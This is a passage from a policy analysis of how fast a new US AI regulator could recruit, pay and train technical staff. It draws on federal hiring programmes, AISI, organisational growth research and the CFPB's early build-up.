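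The personnel office assigned four specialists to work only on CHIPS hiring, three assistants to bring in new staff and three more specialists in reserve. By September 2023, CHIPS had made about 21 hires for each full-time member of the hiring team. At the same rate, an AI regulator that wanted to hire 500 people in a year would need about two dozen personnel staff before it hired anyone else. The NRC's process was slow and had too few support staff, which suggests that these staff would be worth paying for.

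CHIPS staff came from large federal programmes, the semiconductor industry and finance, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2023). FedScoop's *Commerce names five new leaders for CHIPS research and development office* reports that three of the five leaders came from NIST itself, one from a university and one from the staff of a Senate committee. Recruiting from NIST gave the new office managers who knew how NIST worked, but took them away from NIST's laboratories.

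The inspector general criticised the offices for never making a full workforce plan that assessed missing skills. Officials replied that they had no time. They may have been right to hire leaders first, and the audit does not identify any bad hires that a plan would have prevented. But without a plan, it is hard to know whether the 187 people had the skills the offices most needed. Many of the jobs were also in finance and programme management, where there are far more candidates than in model evaluation, so an AI regulator could copy the hiring authorities and the dedicated personnel team and still recruit evaluators more slowly. The jobs also proved insecure, as the subsidy office lost about a third of its staff to layoffs in March 2025.

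### One hundred posts after a year

Suppose an AI regulator opens 100 technical posts on the same day and receives 1,360 applications. Experts spend half an hour reviewing each application and then interview the best 300 candidates, which takes three hours of staff time per candidate. This takes 1,580 hours in total, or a month of full-time work for ten experts, and the regulator finds 136 people it would be happy to hire.

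Suppose the regulator makes 100 offers and 36 people decline, the same share as at the NRC in 2023. A month later it offers those posts to the remaining 36 candidates, and 23 accept. It has now filled 87 posts and has to advertise the other 13 again.

Half the posts need a high-level clearance, which takes nine months from the accepted offer. One in five people waiting for clearance takes another job. Everything else takes the federal average time, and nobody leaves after starting. The last column compares the work these hires could do in the first year with what 100 people could do if all started on day one.

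| | In post at month six | In post at month twelve | Share of a full year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average federal process | 44 | 78 | 34% |
| Direct hire saves 30 days | 44 | 78 | 40% |
| Staff start before clearance | 87 | 87 | 61% |

Direct hire gets people to work a month earlier but does not change the headcount at either date. Letting people start before their clearance helps far more, because it brings in half the workforce months sooner and gives them less reason to take another job. They would have to begin with unclassified work, such as testing publicly released models, and the regulator would have to move or dismiss anyone who failed the checks. If it made everyone wait for clearance and that took a year, it would have only 44 people at month twelve.

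Under the average hiring process, a regulator that needed 180 technical staff would have about 79 after six months and 140 after a year, and they would still be learning the job. The example also assumes that 136 good candidates exist and apply, which is optimistic given that METR has a staff of 30.

Once people can start work before clearance, the main reason the regulator loses candidates is that they decline its offers. If only 18% declined, it would fill 97 of its 100 posts from the same list.

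## Special pay and talent programmes

Higher pay is the obvious way to get more candidates to accept. Most US civil servants are on the General Schedule, a national pay scale with supplements for expensive areas. The law caps their pay at the official salary of an assistant secretary, which is $197,200 in 2026, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Senior scientific posts can pay up to $228,000, but only in agencies with a certified performance appraisal system, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025).

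AISI's pay ceiling is almost the same as the General Schedule's. It pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000), according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The EU AI Office pays less, although its staff owe very little tax. The top AI companies offer seven-figure packages, some of which reach hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. These packages usually include shares, which can lose value, but they are still worth at least five times as much as the government salaries.

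| Employer or post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, posts advertised in 2025 | $55,000 to $120,000 |
| US Tech Force, early-career engineers | about $130,000 to $195,000 |
| AISI, below senior leaders | up to about $195,000 |
| US General Schedule | up to $197,200 |
| US senior scientific posts | up to $228,000 |
| Homeland Security cybersecurity specialists | up to $292,300, or $379,650 in special cases |
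| Technical staff at top AI companies | often $1 million or more |

The Homeland Security figures come from applying the department's 2021 formulas to 2026 salaries. In 2021, the formulas gave $255,800 and $332,100, according to FedScoop.

No regulator is likely to match the companies' pay. Paying 180 technical staff $1 million each would cost $180 million a year, while the draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for all of CAISSI. Paying them the top Homeland Security rate would cost about $68 million a year.

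### Four ways around the pay scale

Congress can give an agency its own pay scale. A 1989 law did this for the federal banking regulators, which compete with banks for examiners, and required them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. Congress gave similar freedom to the SEC in 2002 and the CFPB in 2010. A separate scale is expensive because it also benefits lawyers, administrators and everyone else at the agency, but it avoids having two pay systems in one office. Despite having its own scale, the SEC still had a severe shortage of accountants in 2004.

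Special rates are quicker to introduce because they need no new law. OPM can approve a higher pay table for a named occupation that agencies struggle to fill. In January 2026 it used this power to give certain law enforcement staff a 3.8% rise, when the General Schedule rose by 1%. But special rates have the same ceiling as the General Schedule, $197,200. They could help a regulator hire junior evaluators, but they would not let it offer more to an expert it already wanted to pay the maximum.

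Fixed-term appointments let an agency recruit people who want to work in government for only a few years. Some special pay systems let managers renew these appointments several times.

Central recruitment goes further than sharing candidate lists, because one office advertises the jobs, assesses all applicants and tells agencies whom they can appoint. Each agency still has to choose someone, make an offer and complete the security checks.

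### The Homeland Security cybersecurity system

In December 2014 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security design its own way of hiring and paying cybersecurity staff. The result, the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, took effect in November 2021. It drops the usual grades and fixed job descriptions. The department tests applicants' skills, sets their salaries by those skills and by market rates, and bases raises on performance rather than length of service. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021) reports funding for design and set-up of about $49 million for fiscal 2016 to 2020 and another $13 million for 2021.

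The system took almost seven years to design, more than twice as long as a three-year slowdown. Max Stier, who runs a non-profit that works to improve the civil service, told Congress, "You can't wait seven years for this kind of action," according to FCW's *DHS recent hiring sprint shows promise* (2021).

Hiring was slow even after the launch. The department hoped to make 150 offers by the end of September 2022, but had made about four hires by late August, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Much-hyped effort to help DHS land cyber talent* (2022). By the following April it had made 80 hires (Nextgov/FCW, *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires*, 2023). By May 2024 the department had received nearly 25,000 applications, made just over 345 offers and brought in 189 people, according to its chief information officer (*Testimony of Eric Hysen*, 2024). Fewer than 1% of applicants had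 started work, and the department still had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies. The set-up money comes to about $330,000 for each of the 189 people hired, excluding salaries.

The department's inspector general later reached a similar conclusion, according to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*. The system had brought in several hundred people, compared with an estimate of 2,000.

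Pay limits cannot explain most of this, because the department could offer far more than the General Schedule. Hysen admitted that the launch took too long and said designing a new personnel system was extremely difficult. The system's selection process was demanding, and security clearances delayed some recruits. Federal News Network reports that the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, still used ordinary procedures for most hires in 2023.

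Hysen's best argument for the system was a two-year retention rate of 94%, compared with 80% in the technology industry. That figure deserves little weight because the system had produced about four hires by August 2022, so almost nobody could have served two years by the time he testified in June 2024. Managers still saw some value in the system. In November 2025, ICE's technology office planned to use it more, according to Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025).

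An AI regulator would do better to adopt an existing pay system on its first day than to design an ideal one. A bill could specify the system and let the regulator adjust it later.

### Talent programmes and their targets

The US Digital Service, founded in 2014, popularised the "tour of duty", in which people from technology companies work in government for a few years. Hysen, one of its founders, said it had recruited hundreds of technologists in almost ten years, or dozens a year on average. The US Digital Corps, a fellowship for people early in their careers, had 70 fellows in its 2024 cohort. The Corps graduated its largest class in July 2026, according to *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026).

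The Biden administration's AI hiring drive brought about 250 people into the whole federal government between October 2023 and October 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*. The Department of Homeland Security ran its own drive to hire 50 people for an AI Corps. About four months after announcing the corps, it had received more than 6,000 applications, but only seven people had started work and 19 were completing their entry checks.

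In 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, one of the government's digital offices, and transformed the US Digital Service, as MeriTalk reports. That December it launched the US Tech Force, which recruits engineers centrally and places them in agencies for two years. The programme aimed to hire 1,000 people by the end of March 2026, according to Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025).

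By that deadline, OPM had barely begun to send agencies its lists. Federal News Network's *OPM releases first round of Tech Force candidates* (2026) describes the first two, for software and data engineers. By mid-April agencies had the names of more than 700 candidates. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) gives the later figures:

| 2026 | Tech Force engineers at work |
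|---|---|
| May | 10, with about 200 hired |
| June | about 60 |
| November | about 500 |

From June to November the programme added almost 90 people a month. At that rate it would reach 1,000 around May 2027, more than a year late. Even so, it added 500 engineers in under a year, twice as many as the earlier AI drive, and growth sped up once agencies had worked through the first appointments. A regulator filling 180 technical posts this way would need over a third of those 500 people, and most of them would probably need long training before they could evaluate a frontier model.

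### Does pay set the limit?

Most of these programmes had plenty of applicants. In June 2026, when about 60 Tech Force engineers were at work, OPM had 1,829 qualified technology candidates ready for agencies to hire, according to *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026). An Energy Department official blamed the delay in hiring on lengthy entry procedures, and an official at another agency blamed the hiring preference for veterans. Higher salaries would not have cleared this backlog or the one at CISA, where about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

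Those figures mostly concern software engineers and cybersecurity staff, who are easier to find than model evaluators. AISI provides better evidence on recruiting evaluators. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages to join. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads one of its testing teams, turned down the San Francisco technology industry for a job that pays no more than a senior post on the US General Schedule.

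AISI offers its staff advantages other than pay. They can test powerful models that few outsiders have seen. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it published results six days after the company announced the model. It also publishes some of its research. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that its founders had deliberately kept it free of much of the usual bureaucracy. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles.

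Faster hiring also helps. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* quotes Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, on "Class Approvals", a trial scheme that speeds up appointments but keeps interviews and oversight. Wallich also warns that standard civil-service methods, such as hiding applicants' names, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills.

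The EU AI Office has lower pay, slower hiring and a much smaller pool of eligible candidates. At least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025. Siddhi Pal, a policy researcher, told Transformer that sought-after European experts often went to the United States for higher pay, and that many preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels. Pay clearly matters here, but this case doesn't show how much it matters compared with the other obstacles.

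AISI's success is limited evidence that a regulator could hire enough technical staff at below-market pay. Nobody has published how many people declined to join AISI because of the pay cut or for other reasons, and it needed only about 90 technical staff by August 2025. The people most willing to work for a fifth of their market pay presumably join first, so a regulator that needs twice as many would have to persuade people who care more about money. Several governments are also recruiting from the same group. An agency that lost its access to models or its freedom to publish would have less to offer in place of higher pay.

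The example in which the regulator filled 87 of 100 technical posts gives a rough estimate of what higher pay would cost. If the regulator paid everyone $197,200, its payroll would be $17.2 million. If nearly doubling pay, to $379,650, halved the refusals and let it fill 97 posts, the payroll would rise to $36.8 million. That is an increase of almost $2 million for each of the ten additional people, because the other 87 would get the raise too. This may be worth paying when a missing expert is holding up a whole team, but letting people start before their clearance comes through adds almost as many staff by month twelve and costs far less.

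For roughly the first hundred specialists, fast hiring and interesting work probably matter more than pay, if the agency can pay about as much as AISI. A regulator that needs several hundred should expect pay to limit its hiring, particularly of people with recent experience training frontier models.

### What special treatment costs

Special pay for one group can cause resentment in another. A Homeland Security specialist at the normal pay limit earns 48% more than a colleague at the top of the General Schedule, who may be doing similar work. This gives managers a reason to share the extra money more widely than Congress intended. CISA received more than $138 million between fiscal 2020 and 2024 for bonuses to keep people with specialised cybersecurity skills, but also paid bonuses to staff without such skills, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing,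 Watchdog Finds* (2025). That left less money for the people CISA most needed to keep. The inspector general blamed poor management, and resentment may have played no part.

Agencies rarely check whether spending on special pay and talent programmes works. GAO (2025) examined cybersecurity staffing in five departments and found that none had evaluated whether its efforts to fix problems such as recruitment were effective.

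Short tours make recruits easier to attract but harder to keep. If all 180 technical staff served two-year terms, the regulator would have to hire about 90 people a year to stay the same size. In a three-year slowdown, everyone who joined on the first day would leave a year before it ended. If they needed six months to learn the job, they would spend a quarter of their term learning it. A regulator could avoid much of this by offering renewable terms from the start. A House bill would give technology fellows a faster route to permanent jobs, as Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*.

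Selling shares to avoid a conflict of interest can cost recruits more than the salary cut. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining AISI. The company's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion in mid-2026. At that valuation, a $100,000 stake from early 2023 could be worth up to $22 million, though new shares issued since then would reduce the figure. By comparison, someone who leaves a $1 million annual package for a $197,200 salary loses about $1.6 million over two years.

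The Tech Force has made an exception that lets managers on unpaid leave from technology companies keep shares they have earned but not yet received. FedScoop says the Justice Department has approved this arrangement. An AI regulator could hardly copy it, because the regulator's decisions would affect the value of those shares.

Recruits who plan to return to industry also have a reason to stay on good terms with future employers. US law bars officials with basic pay of $197,220 or more from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave. General Schedule staff earn less than that, so a regulator would need its own rule to cover them, but the law would automatically cover any staff it paid above the threshold. A longer ban would protect the regulator better but make a two-year tour less attractive to recruits.

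## How many newcomers the existing staff can train

An agency can recruit people by hiring quickly and paying well, but its existing staff then have to train them. In the earlier example, a regulator that let people start before their clearance came through filled 87 of its 100 technical posts within six months. If it had ten experienced evaluators at the start, each would have almost nine newcomers to help while also testing models.

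### Penrose's argument

The economist Edith Penrose explained this limit in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). She studied how fast a firm could grow, rather than how large it could become, using interviews with managers, business histories and long visits to companies.

Penrose argues that a firm's managers have experience of the firm and of working together that it cannot hire from outside. New managers gain this experience only by working with the existing ones, whose time the firm needs "even to greet, let alone to install and instruct, the new personnel", as Mahoney (2009) summarises Penrose in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*. The existing managers also have to run the firm's current business, so the time they have left limits how many new managers they can absorb in a given period. If the firm hires more than that, people have to work together before they know how to,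 and the firm becomes less efficient.

Managerial absorptive capacity is the number of recruits an organisation's experienced staff can take on in a given period without neglecting current work. At an AI regulator, those staff would include senior evaluators, inspectors and lawyers as well as managers. This capacity limits how fast an organisation can grow, but not how large it can become, because once the recruits have learned the work, their trainers get their time back and there are more people to train the next group.

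Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, noticed something similar in software. Brooks's law, from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In his example, three people have four months to do 12 person-months of work. After two months they have done only three person-months. Nine remain, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them, which leaves only two making progress. At the end of that month, five trained people have one month to do seven person-months of work.

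They will miss the deadline, but if nothing else goes wrong they will finish after 4.4 months, whereas the original three would have needed five. Brooks himself called his law an outrageous oversimplification, and in this example it holds only if dividing the work again and coordinating a larger team take more than three person-months. Coordination can take that much time because the number of pairs who might need to talk rises faster than the number of people. Three people form three pairs, and five people form ten. Good managers reduce the problem by dividing the work so that most pairs never need to talk.

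In 1989, the economists Ingemar Dierickx and Karel Cool named the general problem "time compression diseconomies", meaning that costs rise when an organisation carries out the same build-up in less time. In one of their examples, a business student who takes a two-year course in one year learns less, even with twice as much teaching. Model evaluators learn partly from one model release after another, and extra teachers cannot make those releases come sooner. A pause on new models would leave evaluators with even fewer releases to learn from, although they could practise on existing models.

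### A formula for sustainable growth

Suppose an agency has *E* experienced staff and always keeps *k* newcomers for each of them, so *k* is its newcomer ratio. If newcomers take *T* years on average to become experienced, *kE/T* of them do so each year. Over the same year, a share *a* of the experienced staff leaves, which removes *aE* people. The number of experienced staff therefore grows at the rate

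*g* = *k/T* − *a*

Total staff grow at the same rate because the agency keeps the ratio constant. Since *g* is a continuous rate, staff grow by a fraction e^*g* − 1 over a full year and double in ln 2 / *g* years.

With one newcomer for every two experienced employees, an assimilation time of one year and 15% attrition, *g* is 0.35. The agency then grows by about 42% a year and doubles in two years. If it started the year with 100 experienced employees and 50 newcomers, it would end with about 142 and 71, having hired 81 people and lost 18.

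This is a simple case of the experience chain, a standard model in system dynamics, a method for simulating how quantities such as staff numbers rise and fall. John Sterman's textbook *Business Dynamics* (2000) covers such models.

The formula is somewhat optimistic because it assumes that newcomers become experienced at a steady rate, so some do within weeks of arriving. If everyone instead takes exactly *T* years to become experienced, *g* solves *g* + *a* = *kg* / (e^(*gT*) − 1). The table compares the two.

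| Newcomers per experienced employee | Assimilation time | Attrition | Yearly growth by the formula | Yearly growth if everyone takes exactly that long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 year | 15% | 42% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 15% | 134% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 years | 15% | 11% | 8% |
| 0.25 | 1 year | 15% | 11% | 9% |
| 1 | 1 year | 15% | 134% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 1 year | 30% | 22% | 17% |

Doubling the assimilation time from one year to two cuts growth by about three-quarters. An agency also needs a newcomer ratio of *aT* just to stay the same size. With 15% attrition and a two-year assimilation time, that is 0.3 newcomers for each experienced employee.

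Taking on more newcomers can make an agency grow faster, as the table might suggest, but only while experienced staff have time to teach them. Suppose that training one newcomer takes 0.3 years of colleagues' time in total, and that each experienced employee can spare 15% of the working year. Each can then train half a newcomer a year (0.15 / 0.3), however many the agency hires. Doubling the number of newcomers per experienced employee from a half to one therefore lengthens training from one year to two, so *k/T* is still 0.5 and *g* is still 0.35. The agency pays twice as many trainees but doesn't gain experienced staff any faster.

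*Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (2016) models a similar trade-off mathematically. A firm's managers divide their time between current production, training new managers and developing new business. If they spend too little time on training, the firm will be short of managers in the next period, but if they spend too much, current production falls.

An agency can train more newcomers by hiring people who need less teaching, giving experienced staff fewer other duties, or persuading more of those staff to stay. One instructor can also teach the law or the agency's computer systems to 30 people at once, but can't watch that many run their first evaluations.

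### Why output can fall while staff numbers rise

Suppose an agency with 40 experienced employees hires 20 newcomers. Each newcomer does 40% as much work as an experienced employee and takes up 30% of a colleague's time. Together the newcomers do the work of eight experienced employees, but training them takes up the time of six. The agency's output rises from the work of 40 experienced employees to the work of 42, a 5% increase from 50% more staff. If each newcomer does only 20% as much as an experienced employee, together they add the work of four, and output falls to 38.

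More generally, output is *E*[1 + *k*(*p* − *m*)], where *p* is the share of a full worker's output that a newcomer produces and *m* is the share of a colleague's time that the newcomer takes up. When *m* is larger than *p*, every additional newcomer reduces output.

In practice *p* rises and *m* falls as people learn. Suppose a newcomer's output rises steadily from nothing to that of a full worker over one year, while the help they need falls steadily from 60% of a colleague's time to none. After four and a half months, the newcomer produces as much as the colleague loses by helping. Nine months after starting, the newcomer has made up for the earlier losses. By the end of the year, the agency has gained a net fifth of a year's work from someone it has paid for a full year.

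On these assumptions, anyone who joined after the third month of a one-year slowdown would reduce the total work the agency did during it. US agencies take an average of 101 days to fill a post, so even people whose posts opened on the first day would arrive slightly too late to help. In a three-year slowdown, the same recruits would each add about 1.9 years of work. People who already know the job would become a net gain much sooner, so an agency with little time should give them priority over promising beginners.

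### Tests of the Penrose effect in companies

If Penrose was right, a firm that grows unusually fast in one period should tend to grow more slowly in the next. Most tests look for this pattern, and the two largest use official employment records. *Organic and Acquisitive Growth* (Lockett, Wiklund and colleagues, 2011) covers Swedish firms, and *Acquisitive and Organic Growth in Penrose's Theory* (Lucini-Paioni, Desyllas and colleagues, 2026) repeats the analysis with Dutch firms. Both separate organic growth, in which a firm hires people itself, from growth by buying other firms.

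| | Sweden | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1987–1996 | 2011–2019 |
| Firms | 11,525 | 144,705 |
| Average years of data per firm | about 9 | about 4 |
| Effect of last year's organic growth on this year's | −0.096 | −0.440 |
| Effect of last year's acquisitions on this year's organic growth | +0.092 | −0.013 |

The Dutch figure of −0.440 means that if a firm's organic growth in one year is ten percentage points higher than usual, its growth the following year is about 4.4 points lower. In Sweden, the drop was about one point. The Dutch effect was stronger among younger firms (−0.539) than older ones (−0.434), and among small firms than large ones, which is discouraging for a new agency. The effect also appeared in firms that had grown by at least 20% a year for three years (−0.406).

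Acquisitions helped firms' later hiring in Sweden but slightly reduced it in the Netherlands. Lucini-Paioni and colleagues found that the Dutch effect turned positive two to four years after a purchase. They suggest that managers first have to spend time combining the two organisations. An agency's nearest equivalent to an acquisition is taking over a whole unit from another department.

The negative effect of organic growth may come largely from the way it was measured. The Dutch study used the Swedish study's method, which compares each year's growth with the same firm's average. An unusually good year raises that average and makes the other years look worse, so growth can seem to reverse when it does not. This is known as Nickell bias. If a firm's growth in one year had nothing to do with its growth in the next, *n* years of data would still give an effect of about −1/*n*, which is −0.11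 with nine years of data and −0.24 with about four. The calculation is rough because it ignores the other variables in the analysis, but the bias could account for all of the Swedish result and a large part of the Dutch one.

An early version of the Swedish study, *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory* (Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson, 2007), used a method that avoids most of this bias. It analysed 6,433 firms that had grown over the decade. Past organic growth had a statistically significant negative effect only in years when a firm was growing. This is weak support, because choosing years by whether the firm grew can itself distort the estimate.

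Firms' growth can also slow for reasons unrelated to managers' time, such as when a large contract ends or when they have used up the easiest opportunities in their market. Lockett and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of expanding management could not by itself explain the slowdown, and they cite the economist Paul Geroski, who doubted that this difficulty was great. An agency with a backlog of legal duties does not run out of work the way a firm runs out of customers, so at least part of the slowdown in these studies would not apply to it.

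### Evidence about the people who do the training

*The Dynamics of Japanese Firm Growth in U.S. Industries* (Tan and Mahoney, 2007) comes closer to measuring training capacity. It compares employment growth in the first three years with growth in the next three at 118 American operations that 92 Japanese manufacturers set up or bought between 1978 and 1990. On average, fast early growth did not lead to a slowdown. But the effect of early growth on later growth depended on how many employees the parent company had sent from Japan. These employees could train local recruits.

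About one employee in ten in the average operation came from Japan. According to the study's coefficients, an extra 100 percentage points of growth in the first period went with about three points less growth in the second for operations with no Japanese staff, and about 13 points more for operations where 24% of staff came from Japan. This fits Penrose's account, but the estimates are imprecise and the slowdown without Japanese staff is small. Companies with a longer history at home also sustained growth better, perhaps because they had established procedures to pass on, which a new agency lacks. Tan and Mahoney describe earlier evidence for the Penrose effect as "supportive, but not robust".

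*Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* (2005) found that fast growth led to slower growth afterwards in highly unionised and globalised industries, and in industries where workers relied heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to write down. Model evaluation also depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

*A Stakeholder Based View of Firm Growth* (Snoeren, 2017) found that profits rise with a firm's growth rate up to a point and then fall, and that this point varies greatly between firms. Law firms are a closer comparison for a regulator, because partners have to supervise and train junior lawyers. *Penrose's The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* describes a study of large American law firms between 1995 and 1999. Firms that had many junior lawyers per partner and also expanded heavily into new specialisms or cities earned significantly less per partner.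 An agency that opened offices or took on new duties during a hiring drive would put the same double strain on its senior staff.

Lee and Kim, in *When Do Startups Scale?* (2024), used job advertisements to find out when American start-ups began hiring managers and sales staff. Those that began within a year of their founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, probably because they expanded before they had tested their product enough. This is not direct evidence of a shortage of trainers, but an agency can make a similar mistake if it hires a large staff before it knows which tests or inspections work.

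The company studies give good reason to believe that training capacity can limit growth, but they do not establish a safe growth rate. The two large European studies also exclude government bodies. Agencies may face a tighter limit than firms because they cannot easily buy a competitor or offer bonuses to keep experienced staff from leaving.

### Newcomer ratios in government

*The Penrose Effect and Emerging Technologies* applies Penrose's argument to the German air service, which doubled in size towards the end of the First World War. The service put experienced personnel in each new unit so that recruits did not have to learn from written instructions alone. The paper credits this method, rather than better technology, with the service's superior performance over opposing air forces in 1918. It also warns that the method took talented people away from other branches. This is a single,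 extreme wartime case, but it suggests that an agency should place experienced people in every team rather than keep all its best people in one, so that recruits can get help without waiting for another office.

In a more recent case, the NRC hired 812 people in fiscal 2006 and 2007. If they all took two years to become fully useful and none left, the commission had roughly 0.3 newcomers for each experienced employee by late 2007. Even at that ratio, its training courses did not have enough places.

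ICE went much further. By June 2026, it had more than 1.4 graduates of its shortened courses for each deportation officer trained under the old rules. But about 3,500 of those graduates were former police officers. If they count as experienced staff, the ratio falls to 0.3. The right figure is probably in between, because former police officers know how to make an arrest but may know little about immigration law.

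During its surge, ICE cut 30 days from the course for new recruits. This let more people graduate each month, but it did not shorten their assimilation time (how long they took to become competent) by 30 days. Part of the teaching moved from the academy to the field, where it took up experienced officers' time.

The TSA hired thousands of screeners for each of its 12 original employees, a ratio that would be unworkable in most organisations. This was possible because screeners could learn the job quickly. A trainer who needs a month to prepare each group can teach 12 groups a year, but a senior evaluator who needs a year to prepare each trainee cannot train people nearly that fast, however much money the regulator has.

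### Signs that an agency is growing too fast

A rising ratio of newcomers to experienced employees is usually the earliest sign that an agency has more newcomers than its staff can train, because it shows up in staff records before the work suffers. To measure it, an agency has to record who can work without regular help, rather than who has finished a course or served a certain number of months. It should calculate the ratio for each team, because an agency with 0.5 newcomers per experienced employee overall may have plenty of experienced lawyers but a testing team made up almost entirely of newcomers.

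Newcomers can often draft a report before they can judge whether it is right, so drafts queue up for the few people who can check them. If 30 evaluation reports are waiting and reviewers finish ten a week, a new report will wait three weeks. Managers can hide the backlog by approving reports after a quick glance, so the agency should have someone recheck a sample of approved reports.

The most serious sign is that experienced staff start to leave. If ten of the 40 experienced employees in the earlier example resign because they are tired of training people, the newcomer ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.67. The remaining 30 spend 20% of their time on training instead of 15%, which gives them more reason to leave too. Output falls from 42 to 32, a fifth below its level before the agency hired anyone. Replacing the ten with beginners would add to the strain. The agency would do better to pause recruitment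 until some of its newcomers can work alone. That will be hard for a director who has promised Congress a certain number of hires.

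## Early weaknesses and habits that last

Besides training recruits for their jobs, a new agency has to settle who decides what, how managers judge people's work and where an unhappy employee can complain. Until it does, even experienced people can work badly together. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in "Social Structure and Organizations" (*Handbook of Organizations*, 1965) that new organisations fail more often than old ones, a pattern he called the liability of newness. He also argued that organisations keep features of the period in which they began, an effect now known as imprinting.

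### Why newness is a weakness

In an established organisation, people usually learn a job from someone who has done it before. An AI regulator's first company inspector has no predecessor and has to work out what to examine, which questions to ask and when to call a lawyer. This takes time and causes quarrels. Two offices may both claim a decision, or each may wait for the other to make it.

Colleagues in a new organisation are also mostly strangers. They don't yet know whose judgement is sound or who will pass on bad news, so they may check one another's work too much or too little. The organisation also has few established relationships with outsiders. Companies don't know whom to call at a new regulator, and no court has yet upheld its rules.

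Stinchcombe thought these problems were worst for organisations of a new type. The CFPB took over work that older agencies had done for decades, and it could hire people who had done it. An AI regulator would have much less to copy.

Unlike the Penrose effect, the liability of newness does not depend on how fast an organisation grows. An agency that hired 200 people on its first day and nobody afterwards would still have untried roles and staff who did not know one another.

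### Why founding conditions persist

Stinchcombe's evidence for imprinting came from comparing American industries that arose in different periods. Farming and retail trade, which are older than the factory, still relied heavily on unpaid family workers in the mid-twentieth century. He suggested that an early way of working can last because it still works well, because people have an interest in it or believe in it, or because no competitor forces a change. The last reason is especially relevant to public agencies, which rarely have competitors.

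Changing an early choice can do harm too. *Labor Pains* (2001), a study of young technology companies in Silicon Valley by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, found that more employees left when a company changed the employment model it had started with. If the same is true of agencies, a regulator that starts with a poor personnel system must either keep it or lose some of the people who joined under it.

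### Do young agencies die more often?

Young organisations tend to fail more often than older ones. In *The Liability of Newness* (1983), John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan found that death rates fell with age among American labour unions, newspapers and semiconductor firms. Some later studies found that the risk rises at first, because a new firm can survive for a while on its founders' money and goodwill.

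Competition seldom puts a government agency out of business. Somebody has to decide to abolish it, and its staff and supporters usually object. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) followed 175 US federal organisations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 (85%) were still operating in 1973. He put their yearly death rate at about half that of businesses.

Kaufman's method could not test the liability of newness properly. He compared two dates, so an agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 would appear on neither list. Many of his 175 organisations had also survived their early years before he began counting. David Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by tracking US agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 62% no longer existed by the end of 1997, and that an agency's risk of termination rose when its political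 opponents came to power. His data also covered a wider range of bodies than Kaufman's, which may explain part of the difference between their results.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and Lewis found that an agency's risk of termination rose during its first years and fell later. One explanation is that politicians need time to learn whether an agency works, and don't want to risk the political damage of closing it before they know. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (2010), Arjen Boin, Sanneke Kuipers and Marco Steenbergen studied agencies created under the New Deal, President Roosevelt's response to the Depression of the 1930s. They found that an agency's legal design affected its chances of survival, but the effects changed as it aged.

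An AI regulator would therefore probably outlive a slowdown of one to three years, unless a hostile government took office. But these studies record whether an agency exists, not whether it does its job well. An agency can also lose much of its capacity while still existing in law, as the CFPB has through staff cuts since 2025. In a public body, the liability of newness is more likely to lead to poor work and unhappy staff than to closure. Both are unusually well documented for the CFPB's first five years.

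### How the consumer bureau built its staff

The CFPB grew from 58 employees in October 2010 to 1,437 in March 2015. The steepest growth came around its opening on 21 July 2011. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2016) counts 212 employees at the end of June that year and 646 at the end of September, so the staff tripled in a single quarter. (GAO's counts run slightly below the bureau's own.)

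A team of federal employees on loan started the hiring from the top. According to ASR Analytics' *Independent Performance Audit of CFPB Operations and Budget* (2011), the team first defined the skills it wanted in associate directors, who would each run a division. Assistant directors came next, and they defined the skills needed in examiners, economists and analysts. This was a sensible order, but the lower ranks filled up before the bureau had finished hiring their managers. In October 2011 it had only four of its six associate directors and 20 of its 36 assistant directors.

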